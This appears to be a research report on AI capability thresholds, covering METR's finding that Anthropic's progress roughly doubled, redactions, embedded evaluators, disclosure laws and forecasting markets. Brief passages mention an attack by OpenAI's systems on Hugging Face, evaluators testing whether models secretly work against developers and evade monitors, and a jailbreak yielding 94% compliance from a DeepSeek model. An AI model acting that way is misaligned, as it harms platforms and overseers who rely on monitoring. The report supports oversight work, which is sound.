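The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

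That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also analysed the data in other reasonable ways, such as with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The original data may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large and weaken the case for a doubling. Another possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case 1.4 would be too low for Anthropic.

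#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably contributed a lot to it in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

The 80% figure is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

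If the rate of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That would still meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which requires the overall rate to double and only a plausible case that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

AI was still mostly assisting human researchers. METR reported that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic was therefore much closer to meeting the threshold by accelerating research than by replacing researchers.

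### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic announced its determination in a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
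- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and its expectations for later models. It removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the last version. In the system card, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to being able to replace its research staff.

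#### How all of these statements can be true

Read quickly, the documents seem to contradict one another, but they concern different things:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it concerns | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic: acceleration is below a factor of 2 | Progress up to July | Leading indicators |
| 5 November | METR: Anthropic may have crossed the threshold | Models that existed on 15 July | Private report and internal data |
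| 5 November | METR: progress is about twice as fast | Anthropic's pace in October | Benchmarks and redacted evidence |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold | One model | Anthropic's assessment of that model |
| 10 November | Anthropic: it has met the threshold | The company's overall progress | Expectations for future models |

Anthropic could have been just below double in July and close to double in October, while expecting later models to exceed it. It could also have released a model during that time that was far from able to replace its researchers.

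The 9 November entry is the most confusing because a system card describes a single model, while a rate of progress is measured across a series of models. Mythos 5.2 could be one more step in an accelerating series without any test of that model showing it. The threshold works well for a company's research programme but poorly in documents about individual models, so a forecaster who asks which model will first meet it may never get an answer.

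### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had met the threshold. METR had found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason, and Cotra thought this satisfied both conditions for acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, and relied only on public documents. The post came out four days before Anthropic announced the same conclusion.

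Anthropic's announcement supports Cotra's view that the threshold had been met, but not necessarily her reason for holding it. Cotra thought the doubling was already happening, whereas Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen next.

The measured acceleration depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. If that progress was 10% faster than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only about a 1.8-fold acceleration under the policy. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes this a realistic concern.

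The late 2025 speedup could itself count as the fastest progress without AI if it came mainly from other factors, as Anthropic believes, and lasted for three generations of models. The company would then have to double that faster rate. On the other hand, if AI was already helping significantly by mid-2025, METR's baseline includes some of that help, and the true acceleration is larger than it looks.

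Cotra's reading is reasonable, and METR's evidence easily satisfies the second condition. But METR didn't measure the baseline that the policy specifies, so its estimate of "about twice" can't show by itself that Anthropic had met the threshold by October.

### The case for a smaller acceleration

Some of the apparent acceleration may have been a single jump, as dprkay's replotting of the index suggested. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one could argue, from the scores of public models alone, that progress jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos but its rate did not otherwise change.

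Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this explanation out. METR found only that the scores made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. METR's position is easier to defend, because a few more data points can't show whether a trend will last. METR's finding about training compute counts against the idea that Anthropic achieved the improvement simply through much larger training runs.

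A more basic objection is that the index may not measure the right thing. The policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole, while METR's conclusion covers tasks that can be clearly specified and graded. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that it's unclear how well it applies to more complex work. Some news reports left out this qualification. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

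Deciding which experiment to run is harder to specify than writing the code for it, and models remain much weaker at tasks that require this kind of judgement. If models improve more slowly at such tasks, overall capabilities could be accelerating by less than the index suggests. They could also be accelerating by more, since a saturated benchmark can hide improvement in the best models.

The public evidence makes some acceleration very likely, but a doubling is uncertain. METR's lowest alternative estimate is above 1, but several of the figures METR published would put Anthropic well below 2.

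### What the redactions hide

METR had more important evidence than benchmarks, but Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted material. Anthropic also withheld its forecasts for future models, on which it based its own determination.

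Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious argument, since helping competitors accelerate would increase the danger that the threshold is meant to address. But the details are also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial concerns led to any particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was difficult to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

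The redacted evidence may not be decisive. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the part it could publish. That may be right, because METR settled on a figure of about two after seeing all the evidence. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Someone who read the full report might be more convinced of the acceleration but no more certain whether the threshold had been met.

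The missing evidence is already affecting forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people shortened their timelines for advanced AI after METR's report. They were relying partly on METR's judgement, and METR said readers had to do this more than would be ideal.

### Can a company meet a threshold by expecting to?

Anthropic's determination is partly a forecast, which its policy allows. The policy already counted projected growth in October 2024, so Anthropic did not add the provision for this determination.

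Forecasts are allowed because much of the evidence, in Anthropic's words, "is derived from lagging indicators", which change only after the thing they measure has changed. A benchmark score appears when a model is ready to test, months after the research behind that model took place, and it takes several models to show a trend.

Averaging adds more delay. Suppose progress suddenly doubles. Six months later, a measure covering the past year will include six months at the old rate and six at the new one:

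(6 × 1 + 6 × 2) ÷ 12 = 1.5

The measure won't reach 2 until a full year after the pace of development doubles. A company that waited until then to act would spend that year developing models at double speed under precautions meant for the slower rate.

The estimates published in 2026 appear to have lagged behind the actual speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. A later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's data on newer internal models raised the figure to about 1.9. The newer models probably made an existing acceleration easier to see, since the rate of progress is unlikely to have changed that much in six weeks.

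The drawback of using forecasts is that later results cannot prove the determination wrong. If measurements in late 2027 show that progress peaked at 1.6 times the baseline, Anthropic will still have met its threshold in November 2026, because the threshold depends on what the company expected. Critics could only argue that the expectation was unreasonable at the time, and they would need the redacted forecasts to do that.

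Anthropic also hasn't specified which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If it had published even a range for its index over the following year, outsiders could have compared that range with later scores. Anthropic announced its determination on 10 November, but that date is a poor estimate of when its progress doubled, which could have happened before July, during the autumn or not at all.

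Disclosing the determination in a prospectus makes Anthropic's motives harder to judge. Investors can sue over a serious omission from a prospectus, so the company had a legal reason to disclose it promptly. It also had a commercial reason to tell investors that its models were about to improve faster. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, set out plans to sell 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion.

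Still, the announcement does not fit well with what Mowshowitz expected in August. He thought that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

### After the determination

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models, but the policy lists measures that the company plans to take at this point:

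- pursue ambitious and possibly unconventional security projects, aimed at protection against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined;
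- report on this work in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent expert.

The logs address a danger that Anthropic described in the prospectus. As AI does more of the research, the company may lose sight of some processes, which could then become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. Anthropic would also rely on AI to help monitor AI, so it needs good evidence that the monitoring models are trustworthy.

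Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and would publish further reports. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, it had also promised to publish more soon about overall acceleration trends. Two days after the determination, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August Risk Report.

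## Independent reports that a level has been reached

The company that built a model holds most of the evidence about whether it has met a threshold, and can refuse to share that evidence even with a parliament. In November 2026, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic to justify its redactions to METR's report on AI research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company would provide neither the full report nor the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

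### What a tester needs

A credible report requires someone who can test the model without its safeguards, see the relevant internal records and publish an unwelcome result. How much each of these matters depends on the threshold.

Safeguards are the main obstacle to independent testing of weapons and hacking capabilities. The model may refuse a tester's questions, or the company may send them to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with cyber requests to Claude Fable 5. If the questions are rerouted, a tester with only public access measures the wrong model.

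Internal records matter more than access to the model for assessing the AI research threshold, because that threshold concerns a company's rate of progress. Brinsa reports that METR assessed this rate without asking to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR relied on internal metrics and interviews, which an ordinary subscriber couldn't have obtained.

Testers also need early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of the finished model shortly before release. A company may use a model internally long before then, and much of the danger depends on the company's own controls. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose far too early in development for a final test to have caught it.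 Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was becoming an embedded evaluator, but the example supports it.

Independence is harder to judge than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements, and evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that METR does accept free use of their models, which it mostly used to analyse data in the Anthropic assessment. That is a small benefit compared with a consulting fee, and METR's dependence on companies for future access is probably a bigger pressure.

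The table compares the main kinds of tester.

| Tester | Can best show | Main blind spot | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How fast the company's models are improving | Weapons, which need different expertise | Anthropic can redact nonpublic information but cannot veto the report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Whether models misbehave and whether monitors catch it | Whether a model is High or Critical | OpenAI can request redactions |
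| Government institutes | Hacking and weapons skills, sometimes before release | The pace of research inside a company | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Specialists such as SecureBio | Skill at particular dangerous tasks | Whether someone could complete every step of an attack | Depends on the contract |
| People with public access | What the released product does | What the model can do without safeguards | The testers themselves |

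### METR at Anthropic

METR's terms have improved over time. Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, METR ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

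On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that it can't block METR from publishing its conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

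The ban on vetoes matters because a company with a veto could hide reviews from readers. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review that it had agreed to on older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have stopped publication or removed any part, though it did neither. Under such terms, readers see only the reviews that a company allows, so a run of published reviews can't show that the company would have allowed a very damaging one.

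In the same review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. The review also shows why access to redacted material matters. Examples redacted from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outside reviewer can also agree with a developer's conclusion while rejecting its argument. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 and automated research was inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one survey question as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the risk report alone, but it agreed because its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field supported the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated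 R&D" section* lists other material METR had from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

This is stronger than an endorsement of the company's reasoning, because METR had evidence that Anthropic didn't supply. The November report on research speed is weaker in this respect, since nearly all the important data came from Anthropic. METR could disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

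Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. If Congress got the report, a few legislators could check METR's reasoning, though the public might still have to trust their conclusions.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the promise. Their tasks are:

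- Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar problems.
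- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of these assignments involves determining whether a model has reached High or Critical. They may produce important evidence about safety, but this first round is unlikely to provide independent confirmation that a model has reached a biological or cyber threshold.

The publication terms also limit what outsiders will learn. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. If one of them crossed a threshold, Transluce could report this to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but not to the public.

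OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so that readers at least know something is missing.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved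 list. Transluce says that its access isn't "employee-like".

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible when a report could help attackers, but it delays public evidence of what assessors find.

### Government institutes and specialist testers

Governments have tested some models before release for years. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving early and near-final versions of o3 to the UK and US government institutes and to METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of its hacking ability and of whether it could plan workable laboratory experiments.

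In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This was strong independent evidence of hacking ability. But the network had no active defenders, so the test couldn't show whether the model can successfully attack a well-protected target, an ability central to OpenAI's definition of Critical.

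The institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models through voluntary agreements with developers. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about real threats, which few private groups have. But they may be unable to publish the details others would need to check their conclusions, especially about weapons.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, whose results anyone can compare across models. Such a test can detect a worrying skill early, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could use the model's help to make a weapon.

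People with only public access to a model can still contribute by running new benchmarks, finding ways around safeguards and reanalysing published data. A model that does something dangerous despite its safeguards clearly has the ability, but a failure doesn't show that the model lacks it, because the safeguards may have caused the failure.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

No current law requires a developer to tell the public on the day a model meets one of its thresholds. The main laws require disclosure when a company releases a model or when something goes wrong.

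| Law | In force | When a company releases a model | At other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Public report, including a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Summary of risks from internal use to a state office, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, after amendments | Safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
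| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Notice within two weeks once a model meets the Act's computing threshold |

SB 53 places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and must explain significant changes within 30 days. It must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

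This gives outsiders dependable evidence about released models. For a model that stays inside the company, the summary goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public may not see it. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term covers events such as deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, so developers don't have to report an incident merely because a model has become capable enough to help with a bioweapon.

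In Europe, companies can comply with the AI Act's binding duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Companies that follow the Code must usually bring in independent evaluators and send the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, in most cases by the time of release. They must also estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk. They have two to 15 days to report serious incidents, depending on the harm. Most of this information goes to regulators, and companies have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

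SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, but they must justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore find out later what a company knew, even if outsiders couldn't at the time.

Beyond these laws, Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge may lead to more outside reports, but it does not replace a deadline.

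### How long independent evidence takes

The table gives the main cases since 2025. "Unknown" means that the companies' announcements don't establish a date.

| Case | Training finished | Internal use | Developer's disclosure | Early independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Unknown | Unknown | 22 May 2025, as a precaution | 28 October 2025, but on sabotage rather than weapons (METR) |
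| ChatGPT agent, biology | Unknown | Unknown | 17 July 2025, as a precaution | April 2025, from a virology test of the older o3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Unknown | Unknown | February 2026, judged below the threshold | 8 May 2026 (METR) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | Unknown | Before its April release | April 2026, with no formal level | April 2026, from the UK AI Security Institute |
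| OpenAI's Astra, hacking | After 7 August 2026 | Under test by 7 August | 7 August, possibly Critical; 1 September, Critical | November 2026, but on software rather than hacking (METR) |
| Anthropic's AI research | By 15 July 2026 for the models METR reviewed | By 15 July | 14 August, below the threshold; 10 November, met | 5 November 2026 (METR) |

The delays vary widely because the testers did different kinds of work. The UK institute could publish its hacking results within about a week of Anthropic's announcement because it already had access and a test ready. METR's first review of Opus 4 came more than five months after the release and concerned a different danger. METR's assessment of research speed appeared 12 weeks after the work began and 113 days after the date of the models its companion review covered.

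Outside evidence can also come before a company's announcement. METR published five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the AI R&D threshold, and the virology result for o3 came about three months before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Neither proved that a model had met a threshold, but both gave forecasters a useful early warning.

The date when a model enters internal use is the hardest to find and may be the most important. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks employees' access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. In the November assessment, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. Unreleased models may already be speeding up research. Benzinga (2026) reported that by 14 August, when Anthropic said its research was not yet twice as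 fast, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its main systems.

#### What the delays mean for a forecast

A forecaster can't simply use the date when a model will become capable enough as the date of a credible report. The two are related like this:

report date = training date + time before outsiders get access + testing time + time for review and redaction

Some of these steps can overlap, and the second term can be negative if outsiders test a model before training ends.

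Suppose a forecaster is certain that a model will meet a threshold in 2027 and thinks each month equally likely. If the credible report always comes four months later, only crossings in the first eight months will be public by the end of the year:

8 ÷ 12 ≈ 67%

If there is also a 30% chance that no credible report ever appears, because the model stays internal or the evidence is secret, the probability falls from 67% to about 47% (67% × 0.7). The forecaster would be right to give 100% for the capability and 47% for public evidence of it.

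The four months and the 30% are only illustrative, and the lag will vary by threshold. Recent cases suggest a lag of days or weeks for hacking, if a government institute has early access, and about three months or more for research speed. For novel weapons, convincing evidence may never become public, because a detailed account of how a model helped would itself be dangerous.

Estimates of when a threshold was reached will therefore usually be too late if they are based on announcements. The error should shrink as embedded evaluators get access to models earlier, unless companies keep their best models internal for longer.

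### Open-weight models and companies without levels

Some companies that release model weights for anyone to download and run have no formal safety levels, so they won't declare that a model has reached one. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, isn't among the twelve companies whose policies METR compared. An outside test could be the first sign that one of its models has crossed a threshold.

Open weights solve several of the access problems. Testers can remove a model's safeguards with further training, run it as long as they like, and publish without asking the developer. Others can then repeat the tests on exactly the same model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. But testers still can't see the company's training records or learn how quickly its research is moving, so they couldn't establish that it had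 met a threshold like Anthropic's for AI research.

CAISI published a government evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best US model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

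The weaker hacking results are evidence that DeepSeek was further from a cyber threshold. The 94% figure shows how little the model's safeguards restricted users, but it doesn't raise the model's level, because thresholds concern ability without safeguards. A less capable model that almost always complies may still be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses.

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). They sorted results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. None reached yellow in hacking or automated AI research, but the researchers couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic was in a similar position with Opus 4 in May 2025, though the zones don't correspond to Anthropic's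 thresholds.

Both evaluations are too old to settle the status of today's models. When DeepSeek released V4, it said the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If the same gap applied to hacking, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview three to six months after Anthropic finished it. The gap in hacking could easily be larger or smaller, because a company can be close behind on general benchmarks and far behind on one dangerous skill, or the reverse.

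Identifying such a model promptly would depend on someone choosing to test it. Automated tests can start on the day of release, but trials with people take weeks or months, and by then many users will have copies that the developer can't recall. A developer with revenue below $500 million is also exempt from SB 53's most extensive duties. But the EU's rules for the most powerful models apply to open-weight models offered in Europe, so regulators there may get evidence even when no US law requires the developer to provide it.

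A forecast of the first system to reach a level should therefore allow for a model whose developer never announces that it has reached that level. Leaving such models out is reasonable only if the question is specifically about a company's determination.

### The false reports of "ASL-4"

Several articles in 2026 reported that Claude Mythos had triggered ASL-4, but Anthropic had made no such finding. By the time it announced Mythos Preview in April, its policy had stopped using numbered levels for future abilities. Anthropic had also placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons and restricted the model voluntarily.

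Anthropic was already using ASL-3 safeguards when it restricted access to a much stronger model because of what the model could do. Someone who remembered the older policy could mistakenly assume that the next level, ASL-4, was the reason. The later AI R&D determination doesn't support the claim, because it came in November, concerned the company's overall progress, and didn't mention ASL-4.

A writer could still argue that Mythos Preview met the older, 2023 sketch of ASL-4, which included the possibility that AI would become the main source of national security risk in a field such as hacking. Mythos Preview's discoveries are relevant evidence, but the argument also needs a comparison with human hackers and other software. It would be the writer's own conclusion, not a level that Anthropic had declared.

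If ten outlets repeat the same misreading of a system card, they provide no more evidence than one. A reader can usually catch this error by checking which version of the policy was in force and looking in the system card for the named threshold and the decision about it.

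## How forecasting questions were worded and how the forecasts turned out

Any bet on when AI will reach a safety level needs a definition, set in advance, of what counts as reaching it. Many of the public bets on ASL-3 were made on Manifold, a website where anyone can open a prediction market and traders bet play money called mana. The person who opens a market writes its rules and normally decides the outcome, so if the wording is vague, that person may have to settle a dispute among the traders alone.

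### Three ASL-3 markets that ask for different dates

Three of these markets have similar titles but different answers:

- Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* asks when the first qualifying system finished training, whichever company built it.
- Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system* asks for the date of the first public report with credible evidence. That can be later than the training date but earlier than the date when people agree that the evidence was good enough.
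- Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* asks when Anthropic finished training the first model that it publicly says it found to qualify.

Suppose OpenAI finished a qualifying model in December 2024 but did not announce it until July 2025, while Anthropic finished one in March 2025 and announced it in May. The training-date market should then resolve to the fourth quarter of 2024, the credible-report market to the second quarter of 2025, and the Anthropic market to the first quarter of 2025.

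All three markets use version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, so that later rewrites can't change the definition. The training-date market has the most detailed rules. A credible research institution must disclose that it has access to a qualifying system, and either that disclosure or a follow-up by another institution must explicitly mention the ASL framework. If traders reasonably disagree about who is credible, the creator can hold a one-week poll. The creator then waits six months before resolving the market, because an earlier qualifying system may be disclosed later.

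Under these rules, traders can vote in a poll for whichever answer pays them. Requiring a mention of the ASL framework makes disclosures easier to recognise, but an equally capable OpenAI model counts only if somebody restates OpenAI's results in Anthropic's terms.

The Anthropic market also has rules for the case where no announcement ever comes. It resolves to "Never" a year after Anthropic closes or permanently stops developing new AI systems. It resolves to N/A, which cancels the bets, a year after Anthropic announces a policy that would prevent it from disclosing the information. Neither rule clearly covers what happened in October 2024, when Anthropic began using "ASL-3" only for safeguards. After that, it had no reason to announce that a model was ASL-3, though it still could.

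#### Why the training-date market resolved to "Other"

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, the creator of Manifold's training-date market started the six-month wait. The announcement would stop counting if Anthropic decided within the six months that the model was only ASL-2. If somebody showed that an older model had qualified earlier, that model would replace Opus 4. Neither happened, and the market resolved to "Other" on 24 November 2025.

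"Other" won because the listed answers stopped at the first quarter of 2025. Traders could have added later quarters, but nobody did. The result therefore only means that the first qualifying system finished training after March 2025. A bet on "Other" would have won whether the trader expected May 2025 or 2035.

The correct answer is uncertain because Anthropic hasn't said when Opus 4 finished training. The model was released only seven weeks after the end of March, and if training ended before April, the correct answer was the first quarter.

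The fixed definition causes a bigger problem. Under version 1.0, a model could also reach ASL-3 through the autonomy test, with its lenient rule that one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. With the simplest version of METR's curve (b = 1), its expected success rate on an eight-hour task, the longest kind in the test, is:

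1 ÷ (1 + 8) ≈ 11%

A model with an 11% chance on each attempt has about a 69% chance of at least one success in ten. The chance is higher on shorter tasks, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have passed the original test. If it did, the correct answer would have been the first quarter of 2025 or even earlier. But models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and never on others, and extra attempts then help much less. Nobody published results for the original test during the six-month wait, so the question remained open. Keeping the definition fixed protected traders from later rewrites, but by 2025 no one was testing models against it.

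#### The other two markets

The credible-report market's final resolution is unconfirmed, but the natural answer is the second quarter of 2025. On 24 May, two days after Anthropic's announcement, traders on Manifold gave that quarter a 76% probability. Someone who already counted April's virology result for OpenAI's o3 as credible evidence would reach the same answer. This market handles disagreement better than the others because people can disagree about which report came first and still agree on the quarter.

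The Anthropic market has no confirmed resolution either. Resolving it requires a clear statement that Anthropic has determined a model qualifies, but Anthropic's statements have been about safeguards. It also requires a training date, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

The Manifold market's odds were a poor guide. In one snapshot from spring 2025, it showed a combined 35% on the four quarters from late 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. Any of those answers could win only if Anthropic announced that an older model it had already judged to be below ASL-3 had qualified all along. Eleven people had traded, and apparently nobody thought it worthwhile to correct the odds, which would have meant tying up play money for months or years for a small gain.

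### "Cannot rule out" and the announcement market

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* looks like an easier question because it has only two answers and a deadline at the end of 2025. Its creator defined "announce" as public messaging that "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" asserts that a system is ASL-3. In April 2025, Manifold showed a 72% chance of Yes, with 27 traders.

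When Anthropic activated the safeguards in May, the creator planned to resolve the market to Yes the next morning unless someone objected. A trader pointed out that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. The creator agreed that this was significant hedging and decided to wait for a final determination.

The odds on Yes were 93% on 24 May and 89% in July, but *AI and Biological Risk*, published later that year, cited 37%. No news about Opus 4 explains a fall of that size. As the deadline approached without a firmer statement from Anthropic, traders probably came to expect that the creator would take "without hedging" literally.

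The final resolution is unconfirmed, but No fits the question's wording better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, stated that "ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate", which describes the safeguards, not the model's level. As late as June 2026, Anthropic was unsure whether a much stronger model met the threshold for known weapons. On a strict reading, Anthropic therefore never made the unhedged announcement, although it had put the protections in place.

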